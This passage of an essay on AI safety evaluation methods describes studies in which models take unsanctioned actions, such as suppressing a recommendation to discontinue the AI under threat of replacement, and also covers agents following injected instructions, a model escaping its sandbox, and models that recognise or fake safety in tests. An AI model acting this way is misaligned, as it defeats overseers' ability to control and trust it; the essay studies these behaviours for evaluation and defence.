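| Six configurations, 36 runs each | 5% at most | 5% at most if the array covers them, 100% if not |
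| New random values in every run | 1.3% | 11% |

Random draws seem better when changing a setting takes no effort, as in most software tests. A covering array makes more sense when each configuration takes a lot of work to set up, as on a test track, or when the evaluator needs a guarantee that every pair of settings occurs.

### Twelve factors in eleven environments

Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model had an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions of its own that people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that chooses messages for a chief executive could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the AI. The researchers varied 12 factors, each with two to eight values. A full factorial design would have had about 7.4 million combinations for each model and environment, so they drew combinations at random instead. They collected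 628,653 runs from 23 models, and 21% of the runs showed unsanctioned behaviour.

They then fitted this formula:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

Here b is the baseline for a given model and environment, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is how much the value of factor i shifts the logarithm of the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Doubling them takes a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger effect than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

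Four factors had the largest effects:

- whether the system prompt gave the model a goal
- whether the model's goal conflicted with what people in the scenario wanted
- whether the instructions discouraged actions that people would not approve of
- whether the instructions encouraged the model to act independently or to consult people

Goals and goal conflicts had the most consistent effects. As expected, they increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases where their effect was clear.

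The researchers also asked how much of the behaviour looked strategic. They classed six factors as strategic because the convergence thesis predicts that they should matter, such as a threat of replacement, human oversight of the model's actions, and whether the action would succeed. To compare these with the other six, they fitted the formula with the strategic factors only (A), the others only (B), all twelve (C) and none (D), and scored how well each version predicted the data. The strategic share is

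share = ½ · [(A − D) + (C − B)] / (C − D)

The strategic group's share is its Shapley value divided by the total. Suppose the scores are 100 for A, 120 for B, 200 for C and 0 for D. The strategic factors add 100 when they come first and 80 when they come last, an average of 90, so their share is 90/200, or 45%.

In the actual data, the share was slightly over half on average and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It had no clear trend with capability. Järviniemi and colleagues say they don't know whether half is a lot. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, especially Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. But much of that came from one environment, where the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending an urgent email, which may be a sensible response to a tense situation.

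Whether the unsanctioned action would succeed had little effect on the models' behavior, which is some evidence that consequences didn't strongly drive them. However, the clues about success were subtler than those about threats and conflicts, which ran to several paragraphs. The models may have missed the clues about success, in which case we can't infer much from the small effect about how they would respond to a clear prospect of success.

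A more general limitation is that the formula adds the effects together, with no term for two factors that matter only in combination, so it would describe the car sensor badly. In a few selected cases, the researchers estimated how much of the predictable variation their formulas captured. Formulas with extra details of each environment captured about half on average, and those with only the twelve factors often captured much less. Interactions between factors could account for some of the rest.

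The published data may allow others to look for them, because the researchers drew each factor independently. Some combinations have few runs, though. The strictest instruction to consult people and the most detailed instruction against misalignment each appeared in 5% of runs, so they should appear together in 0.25%, or about 1,600 runs. That is about six runs for each of the 23 models in each of the 11 environments.

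In the first versions of the environments, the models usually showed no unsanctioned behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues revised the environments until some appeared. This can produce a false effect. Suppose an evaluator keeps adjusting a scenario that includes a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Some of the drop would probably have followed any change, because the evaluator had tuned that exact version to produce misbehaviour. The researchers therefore tried out each revision on randomly chosen models and factor values. This makes the comparisons between factors fairer, but the rates still come from scenarios they designed to bring out bad behaviour.

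### Matched worlds with one hazard or four

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (September 2026), Lia and Dipta created as many as six versions of each of 618 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps. One version had no hazard, up to four had a single hazard each, and the last had all of them. The user's request and the correct result were the same in every version, so any change in the pass rate came from the hazards or from chance.

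In one task, the user wants to change the password of a payment account. The four hazards are as follows:

- Authority: an acquaintance emails to suggest a different password.
- Injection: a fake message from the payment company asks for the new password.
- Boundary: a friend asks the agent to text the password, which would mean using an app that the task doesn't involve.
- Fault: the attempt to change the password returns an error that doesn't say whether the change went through.

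The table gives averages for 16 models. "Cost" is the share of the original pass rate that a hazard removed.

| Version | Pass rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 69.5% | |
| Authority only | 37.7% | 42.2% |
| Fault only | 56.6% | 21.8% |
| Boundary only | 53.6% | 19.3% |
| Injection only | 62.8% | 9.7% |
| All hazards | 31.3% | |

Injected text did the least damage here, although it is among the most studied threats to agents. An evaluator who varied only injected text would have missed most of the problem.

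Applied one at a time, the hazards lowered the pass rate by amounts that add up to 67.3 percentage points, but applied together they lowered it by only 38.2. The combined drop is smaller partly because a task can fail only once. But if the hazards had acted independently, the pass rate with all of them would have been about 21.4%, well below the actual 31.3%. Lia and Dipta suggest that the hazards often make the same tasks fail.

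Of the failures recorded with all hazards present, such as a repeated payment or a false claim of success, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. The researchers call this figure an upper bound, and chance could account for part of it. For example, if a hazard caused a certain failure in half of all runs, whether or not other hazards were present, half of those failures in the combined runs would have no counterpart in the matching single-hazard run, even though the hazards had not interacted.

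Four hazards have 16 possible combinations, and the study tried six of them. It left out all the pairs and triples, so when a failure required more than one hazard, the results can't show which ones were responsible. For a task with all four hazards, adding the six pairs would increase the number of versions from six to twelve.

The combined version was not always the hardest. Four models passed more often with all the hazards than with the authority hazard alone.

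| Model | Authority only | All hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45.6% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.9% | 27.5% |

The difference for Gemini is small enough to be chance, but for the two Claude models it is more than ten points. Perhaps one suspicious message makes a model respond more cautiously to the others, although nobody has tested this explanation. Whatever the cause, evaluators can't assume that turning on every factor at once gives the worst case.

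Planting a hazard in a task also didn't guarantee that the agent would encounter it. With all hazards present, the authority message reached the agent in 77% of runs on average, ranging from 50% for one of the weaker models to 98% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.1 encountered the injected text in 71% of runs and almost never acted on it, which is good evidence that it resists such text. An agent that never opened the message would have had the same low count, but this wouldn't be evidence of resistance.

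The location of a hazard also seemed to matter. Injected text turned 3.6% of passes into failures when it appeared in an email and 24.3% when it appeared in a text message. The two groups contained different tasks, so location may not explain the whole difference, but the result suggests that "injection present" is too coarse a value for a factor.

### Why an incomplete list is still useful

One objection is that no list of factors is ever complete. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes a version of this argument. To argue from evaluations that a model is safe, evaluators must assume they have considered every route to serious harm, including routes that the model could find and they could not. This assumption may be defensible for misuse, since evaluators need to consider only what human attackers would think of. Barnett and Thiergart consider it much harder to justify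 for a model acting by itself.

The objection is right about unconditional claims of safety, because no design can expose a hazard that depends on an unlisted factor that stayed the same in every run. But the list is still useful. A developer who has written "network access: off in all runs" can act on that information, and so can a customer who reads it.

Evaluators can also vary things they haven't thought of. If they take test tasks from many real customers instead of writing them all from one template, file formats, writing styles and much else will vary. They can't measure the effect of each, but they will have some chance of seeing the harm. They can look for the cause afterwards and add it to the list for the next evaluation.

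### Test it, forbid it or monitor for it

For each factor value on the list that had no exposures, the developer has three reasonable choices.

Testing is the obvious one and, as the network example shows, it is often cheap.

If testing a factor at some value would be too dangerous or expensive, the developer can forbid that value in deployment. BMW's system, for example, operates only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, so Werling and colleagues did not have to show that it could cope with a country road. The product has to enforce the restriction. If the terms of use prohibit network access but customers can turn it on from a menu, some of them will, so runs with the network on still belong in the relevant range.

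The third choice is to allow the value, monitor for it, and retest when it appears. The monitor has to detect the factor and not just the harm, so it should raise an alert when an agent gains network access, before anyone reports missing files. This choice suits conditions that seem unlikely and harms that people can reverse. If the invented agent ran ten times with the network on before anybody responded to the alert, it would have a 57% chance of doing harm at least once.

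Monitoring also helps with later changes to the product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a system may gain tools or responsibilities after its evaluation, which makes the earlier findings incomplete. OpenAI had to add tests after its long-running model escaped its sandbox during internal use. A developer who decides in advance which changes require a new test is less likely to discover the need for one through an incident.

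### Declaring what the tests left out

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. For a model that already exists, the main assumptions are that the evaluators considered all relevant threats, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real dangerous task, and that the evaluators brought out the model's full abilities. If a developer can't justify these assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart think nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests. They would let developers withhold details from publication if those details could alert attackers to new threats.

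They go further and argue that development of high-risk systems should stop unless the assumptions are very likely to hold. They also say developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, so a regulator who adopted the whole proposal might have to halt much of this work at once. People who reject that conclusion can still accept the argument for disclosure, which takes little effort and lets others check the reasoning.

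Both language-model studies already do some of this. Järviniemi and colleagues published a table showing which factors they varied in each of their six families of environments. The table marks seven of its 72 entries as not varied, so readers can see that the zeros the formula assigns to the corresponding effects are a convention, not a finding. Lia and Dipta found that 27 of their 618 tasks could not carry all four hazards, and recorded the reason for every omission.

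A declaration for the invented agent could be as short as this one, which supposes that every test run had at most 20 steps.

| Factor | Values tested | Values not tested | What the developer will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English and French, network off | all others | test each language before offering it |
| Network access | off | on | forbid it: the software keeps the network off |
| Run length | up to 20 steps | longer runs | monitor: pause the agent at step 21 and retest before allowing more |
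| Messages from outsiders | none | any | test before release |

The table should also state which combinations the evaluators tried, because a list of single factors can make the coverage look better than it was. If the developer later tests messages from outsiders only in English, no French run will have included one.

The summary that most people read needs the same care. It would be too broad to write, "We tested the agent 1,000 times and found no harmful behaviour. Neither language nor network access affected its safety." The first sentence is true but omits the test conditions. The second is unsupported because the tests never varied language or network access, so they could not show whether either one affected safety.

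A well-scoped version would be: "The agent took no harmful action in 500 runs in English and 500 in French, all with the network off and at most 20 steps. Under those conditions, we are 95% confident for each language that the rate of harm is below 0.6%. We have not tested the agent with network access, and the product does not allow it." A customer who wants network access can see that the developer would have to run new tests first.

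## Evidence from inside the model

Evaluators can turn on network access or lengthen a run, but they have no setting that turns off a model's recognition that it is being tested. Mythos 5 kept treating its targets as simulated even after researchers edited its prompt to make clear that they were real. Factors like this lie partly inside the model, where someone with access to its internals can try to measure or change them.

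A language model converts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then into long lists of numbers called activations. A series of layers transforms the activations using weights, which are numbers set during training, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Anyone who has the weights can record the activations during a run, or change them partway through and run the remaining layers on the changed values.

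The harmful and harmless agents in the network example left identical test records, but their weights would differ. Examining the weights might reveal that network access could influence an agent's behavior, even if no test switched it on.

### Editing activations

Researchers often look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as refusal. A common way to find one is to average the activations over texts that express the concept and subtract the average over texts that don't. Adding some of this difference during a run should make the model express the concept more, but often it barely does. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why by splitting the effect of a small edit into three factors:

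change in P ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

Here P is the probability that the next token expresses the concept, v is the edit, and J converts the edit into changes in every token's score. The label r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The correlation and the standard deviations (σ) weight each token by its current probability.

- Capacity, σ(Jv), is how much the edit changes the output at all.
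- Responsiveness, σ(r), is how far the context allows the concept to be promoted. Because r is always 0 or 1, this equals √(P(1 − P)).
- Alignment, corr(r, Jv), is how well the edit favours the concept's tokens over others. It can be negative.

Responsiveness is 0.5 when P is one half and about 0.01 when P is 1 in 10,000. With the other factors equal, the same small edit therefore changes the probability about one-fiftieth as much in the second context.

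Shafran and Geva tested the formula on 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They took 16,000 passages of web text, edited the activations at one of the last eight positions and measured the change in the concept's probability at the end. They compared cases in the top quarter for each factor with those in the bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse it, so that adding a concept's direction suppressed the concept. When all three factors were low, the effect was close to zero.

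The best direction for a concept also varied between contexts. When Shafran and Geva applied the best direction from one context to another, it kept less than a tenth of its alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later layers.

An evaluator who edits activations to look for a latent hazard can therefore get a misleading null result. In ordinary test prompts, the tokens that would begin a harmful action may be very unlikely, so responsiveness is low and even an edit along the right direction has little effect. The null result applies only to the contexts where the evaluator made the edit. The experiment measured words rather than actions, and most of its concepts were harmless, so it is better evidence about how edits work than about hazards.

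*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sensitivity calculation to estimate, in bits, an upper bound on how much a stretch of a prompt can influence the output. In the paper's example, a job applicant's CV includes an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. The instruction scores 82 bits, compared with 27 for the employer's hiring criteria and 16 for neutral text. The proof that the measure doesn't understate influence holds only for small changes around one particular prompt, so it doesn't bound the influence of a message or tool that the prompt didn't contain.

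### Estimating harm without a harmful input

A red team may find no harmful inputs because none exist or because they are too rare. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of harm from the model's structure, without finding an input that causes it. Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once. If the features are independent and each is active in 1% of runs, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No feasible number of tests would produce this event, but an evaluator could calculate its probability after measuring each feature separately.

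One version of the method works layer by layer:

1. Describe the whole distribution of inputs by its averages and by how its values vary together.
2. Calculate approximately what the first layer does to those figures.
3. Repeat for each layer until the last one gives a probability of harm.

The Center is especially interested in models that pretend to be safe. Such a model might occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity to cause harm. Even if this happens far too rarely for testers to see, it could make the model's estimated probability of harm much higher than that of a model that really is safe.

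The Center also describes how the layer-by-layer version can fail. For example, a network's first layer might calculate a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer might calculate the same function again and output 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the probability of a 1 is 100%. But a method that doesn't keep track of how the first answer was calculated treats the two as separate coin tosses and estimates 50%.

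So far, researchers have demonstrated such estimates mainly in small or artificial models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often small language models would choose a given rare token. It compared importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that produce the token, with extrapolation from activations. Both did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did best. This is somewhat disappointing for the Center's proposal, because the more successful method still depends on finding the inputs.

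Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same problem in models with one, two or four layers, for tokens with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, searching for inputs that produce them often found none and gave an estimate of zero, although the true probability was positive. An earlier activation method avoids these zeros by splitting each recorded activation into two parts and recombining parts from different inputs, so 1,000 activations give a million combinations. It assumes the parts are independent, and it tended to overestimate the probability of rare events.

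Parulekar and Liu's alternative does with activations what Eshra and colleagues did with prompts: it keeps those that come closest to producing the token, generates others near them and repeats. Which activation method is better depends on the cost of different errors. One existing penalty is

penalty = ln m + 1/m − 1

where m is the estimate divided by the true probability. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, one ten times too low costs 6.7, and an estimate of zero costs infinity. With penalties this lopsided, the older method could do better because it errs on the high side. When errors in both directions cost about the same, the new method was better in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied in the two-layer model. Parulekar and Liu also propose a penalty that stays finite at zero, so that evaluators can compare methods that sometimes find nothing.

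A team at the Alignment Research Center has also estimated a network's average output without running any inputs through it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. For the same amount of computation, the method was sometimes more than 100 times as accurate as sampling, measured by squared error, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. However, the networks were untrained, with random weights. The Center warns that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Training selects weights for a purpose, so parts of the network may work together in ways that would be very unlikely by chance. The Center hopes to start from an estimate for random weights and update it as training proceeds.

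None of these experiments estimated the chance that a model would take a harmful action. Estimating this chance would also require a reliable detector of harmful actions, which the Center does not yet know how to build.

An evaluator using these methods doesn't need to have sampled a dangerous condition, but the input distribution must give that condition some probability. If the distribution describes only runs with the network off, even a perfect estimate for the invented agent will be zero. The Center suggests widening the distribution with random noise or with inputs from a red team's methods. It acknowledges that this could still miss a model that behaves dangerously only on one particular input the red team doesn't know about.

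### What a probe can measure

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and reports whether the model is in some internal state. In Srivastava's theory, that state is the hidden switch that some inputs turn on. The quality of a probe is

γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1

where sensitivity is the share of runs with the switch on that the probe flags, and specificity is the share with it off that the probe leaves unflagged. A perfect probe has a γ of 1, and one that guesses has a γ of 0. Srivastava gives the number of samples that should be enough to estimate the risk in deployment to within an error e, with a failure probability of at most η:

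m ≥ 18/(γ²e²) · ln(12/η)

The number of samples required is proportional to 1/(γe)², so halving either γ or e quadruples it. The table uses a 5% chance of failure.

| Sensitivity and specificity | γ | Samples for an error of 5 points | Samples for an error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% each | 0.98 | 41,000 | 1.0 million |
| 90% each | 0.80 | 62,000 | 1.5 million |
| 70% each | 0.40 | 247,000 | 6.2 million |

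The evaluator needs this many samples from deployment and as many again from the tests. Srivastava's comparison of evaluators with and without a probe is uneven, because those without one had no deployment samples. If harm is visible in the deployment samples, averaging it directly takes only about 740 samples for an error of 5 points, by the inequality Srivastava uses. A probe is more useful when harm is hard to see or appears late, as when a customer doesn't notice missing files for weeks.

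Part of the result is sound, because we can correct for the probe's errors when estimating how often the switch is on. If a probe with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 14% of deployment runs, the corrected share is (0.14 − 0.10)/0.8, or about 5%. About 1,150 deployment runs are enough to estimate this share to within five points.

Srivastava's method for estimating how much harm the switch causes has an error. Suppose the switch is on in 1% of the runs used to estimate harm, and harm occurs in all of those runs and no others. With the same probe, only 8.3% of the flagged runs really have the switch on. Srivastava's correction then estimates a harm rate of 9.4% for runs with the switch on, when the true rate is 100%. The proof drops a term for how often the switch is on, so the sample sizes in the table don't guarantee the stated accuracy. If the switch was never on in the runs used to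 estimate harm, no correction could help, because every flag would be a false alarm.

Before release, an evaluator has to use a substitute for deployment samples. Srivastava calculates that this adds an error of up to τL, where τ is the largest difference between any event's probability under the substitute and its probability in deployment, and L is the extra harm when the switch is on. Suppose the substitute for the invented agent has the network off in every run but is otherwise accurate. Then τ is 0.5 and L is 0.08, so the added error could be four percentage points, which is the agent's entire rate of harm in deployment.

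### An edit that looks harmless

Editing activations can also produce effects that the evaluator doesn't notice. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes four activations, h₁ to h₄, and calculates three hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

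u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

It then scores three classes and chooses the highest, with ties going to the earlier letter:

A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + v − 1

Here the context supplies the number v. Real inputs produce only four sets of activations. Two belong to class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two to class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit u₃ is zero for all four.

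A researcher wants an edit that turns B into A. The mean A activation minus the mean B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), where u₁ and u₂ are zero and u₃ is 0.5. The table shows the scores for A, B and C before and after the edit.

| Context (v) | Scores before | Class before | Scores after | Class after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.25, −1 | B | 0.25, 0.25, −0.5 | A |
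| 0.5 | 0, 0.25, −0.5 | B | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | A |
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0 | B | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | C |
| 1.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | C | 0.25, 0.25, 1 | C |

In contexts where v is 0.75 or less, the edit appears to work as the researcher intended. Above 0.75, the edited network chooses C, although the original state doesn't lead to C until v exceeds 1.25. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, meaning one that has no visible effect in some contexts but alters behaviour in others. A researcher who tested the edit only at low values of v would leave v as an unexercised factor and miss the change.

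Even at low v, the edit produces the right answer through u₃, which is never active on real inputs, so its success doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A. If the researcher moves the edited state to the nearest point between the two real A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three hidden units are zero and, at low v, the network outputs B again.

### Which internal states real inputs can reach

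The fourth activation in the edited state is −0.5, but real inputs produce only 0 or 1. An effect that depends on such a state might be impossible for any user or attacker to cause. If an agent in a hazard evaluation starts deleting files after an edit, the edit may have exposed a latent hazard, or it may have pushed the agent into a state that no input can produce. Impossible combinations of inputs, such as a person who lives in two places at once, create the same problem.

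The difficulty also occurs in language models, where Grant and colleagues found that three common editing methods moved activations away from their natural distribution. In a model with 7 billion weights, they reduced this shift without losing accuracy by penalizing it when training the editing method. But they caution that a smaller shift doesn't guarantee that hidden routes like u₃ stay inactive.

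Estimates of tail risk have a related problem. Parulekar and Liu's method generates activations from a fitted model of typical ones, so its estimates can be wrong where the fit is poor. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network that checks its own activations for consistency. Real inputs always pass the check, but an estimate that includes activations that no input can produce would wrongly give the check some chance of failing.

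The small network's four real states are known, but in a large model, a state that no test produced may be unreachable or may arise under an untested condition. Evaluators looking for latent hazards need to find the states that arise under untested conditions. Keeping every edit close to the activations seen in tests would make the results more faithful to how the model behaved in those tests, but could exclude these states. It seems better to treat a harmful edited state as a lead and then look for an input that produces something similar. Finding one would show that the hazard is real, but a failed search would leave the question open.

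Probes have a similar gap if evaluators train them only on test inputs. A probe for a state that never occurred in the tests has no positive examples to learn from, and evaluators can't measure its sensitivity to that state. The Center makes a related point about sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features. If catastrophic inputs are rare, the training data probably includes none, and the autoencoder may not learn the features that would reveal them.

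An evaluator could get positive examples from a model with a planted hazard, but a hazard that arose by accident, as in conditional misalignment, may look different inside the model. Suppose a probe has a specificity of 90% and catches 90% of planted cases but only 20% of accidental ones. If the accidental hazard is active in 5% of deployment runs, the probe will flag 0.2 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 10.5% of them. Correcting this rate using the specificity and the 90% sensitivity measured on planted cases gives an estimate of about 0.6%, roughly an eighth of the true figure.

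A probe can also detect a state through a direction that has little effect on the model's behaviour. When Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to directions with high capacity, detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the directions steered the four models 17% to 118% better. If editing along an ordinary probe's direction doesn't change the behaviour, the direction may therefore be a poor one for controlling it, even if the probe detects the state well.
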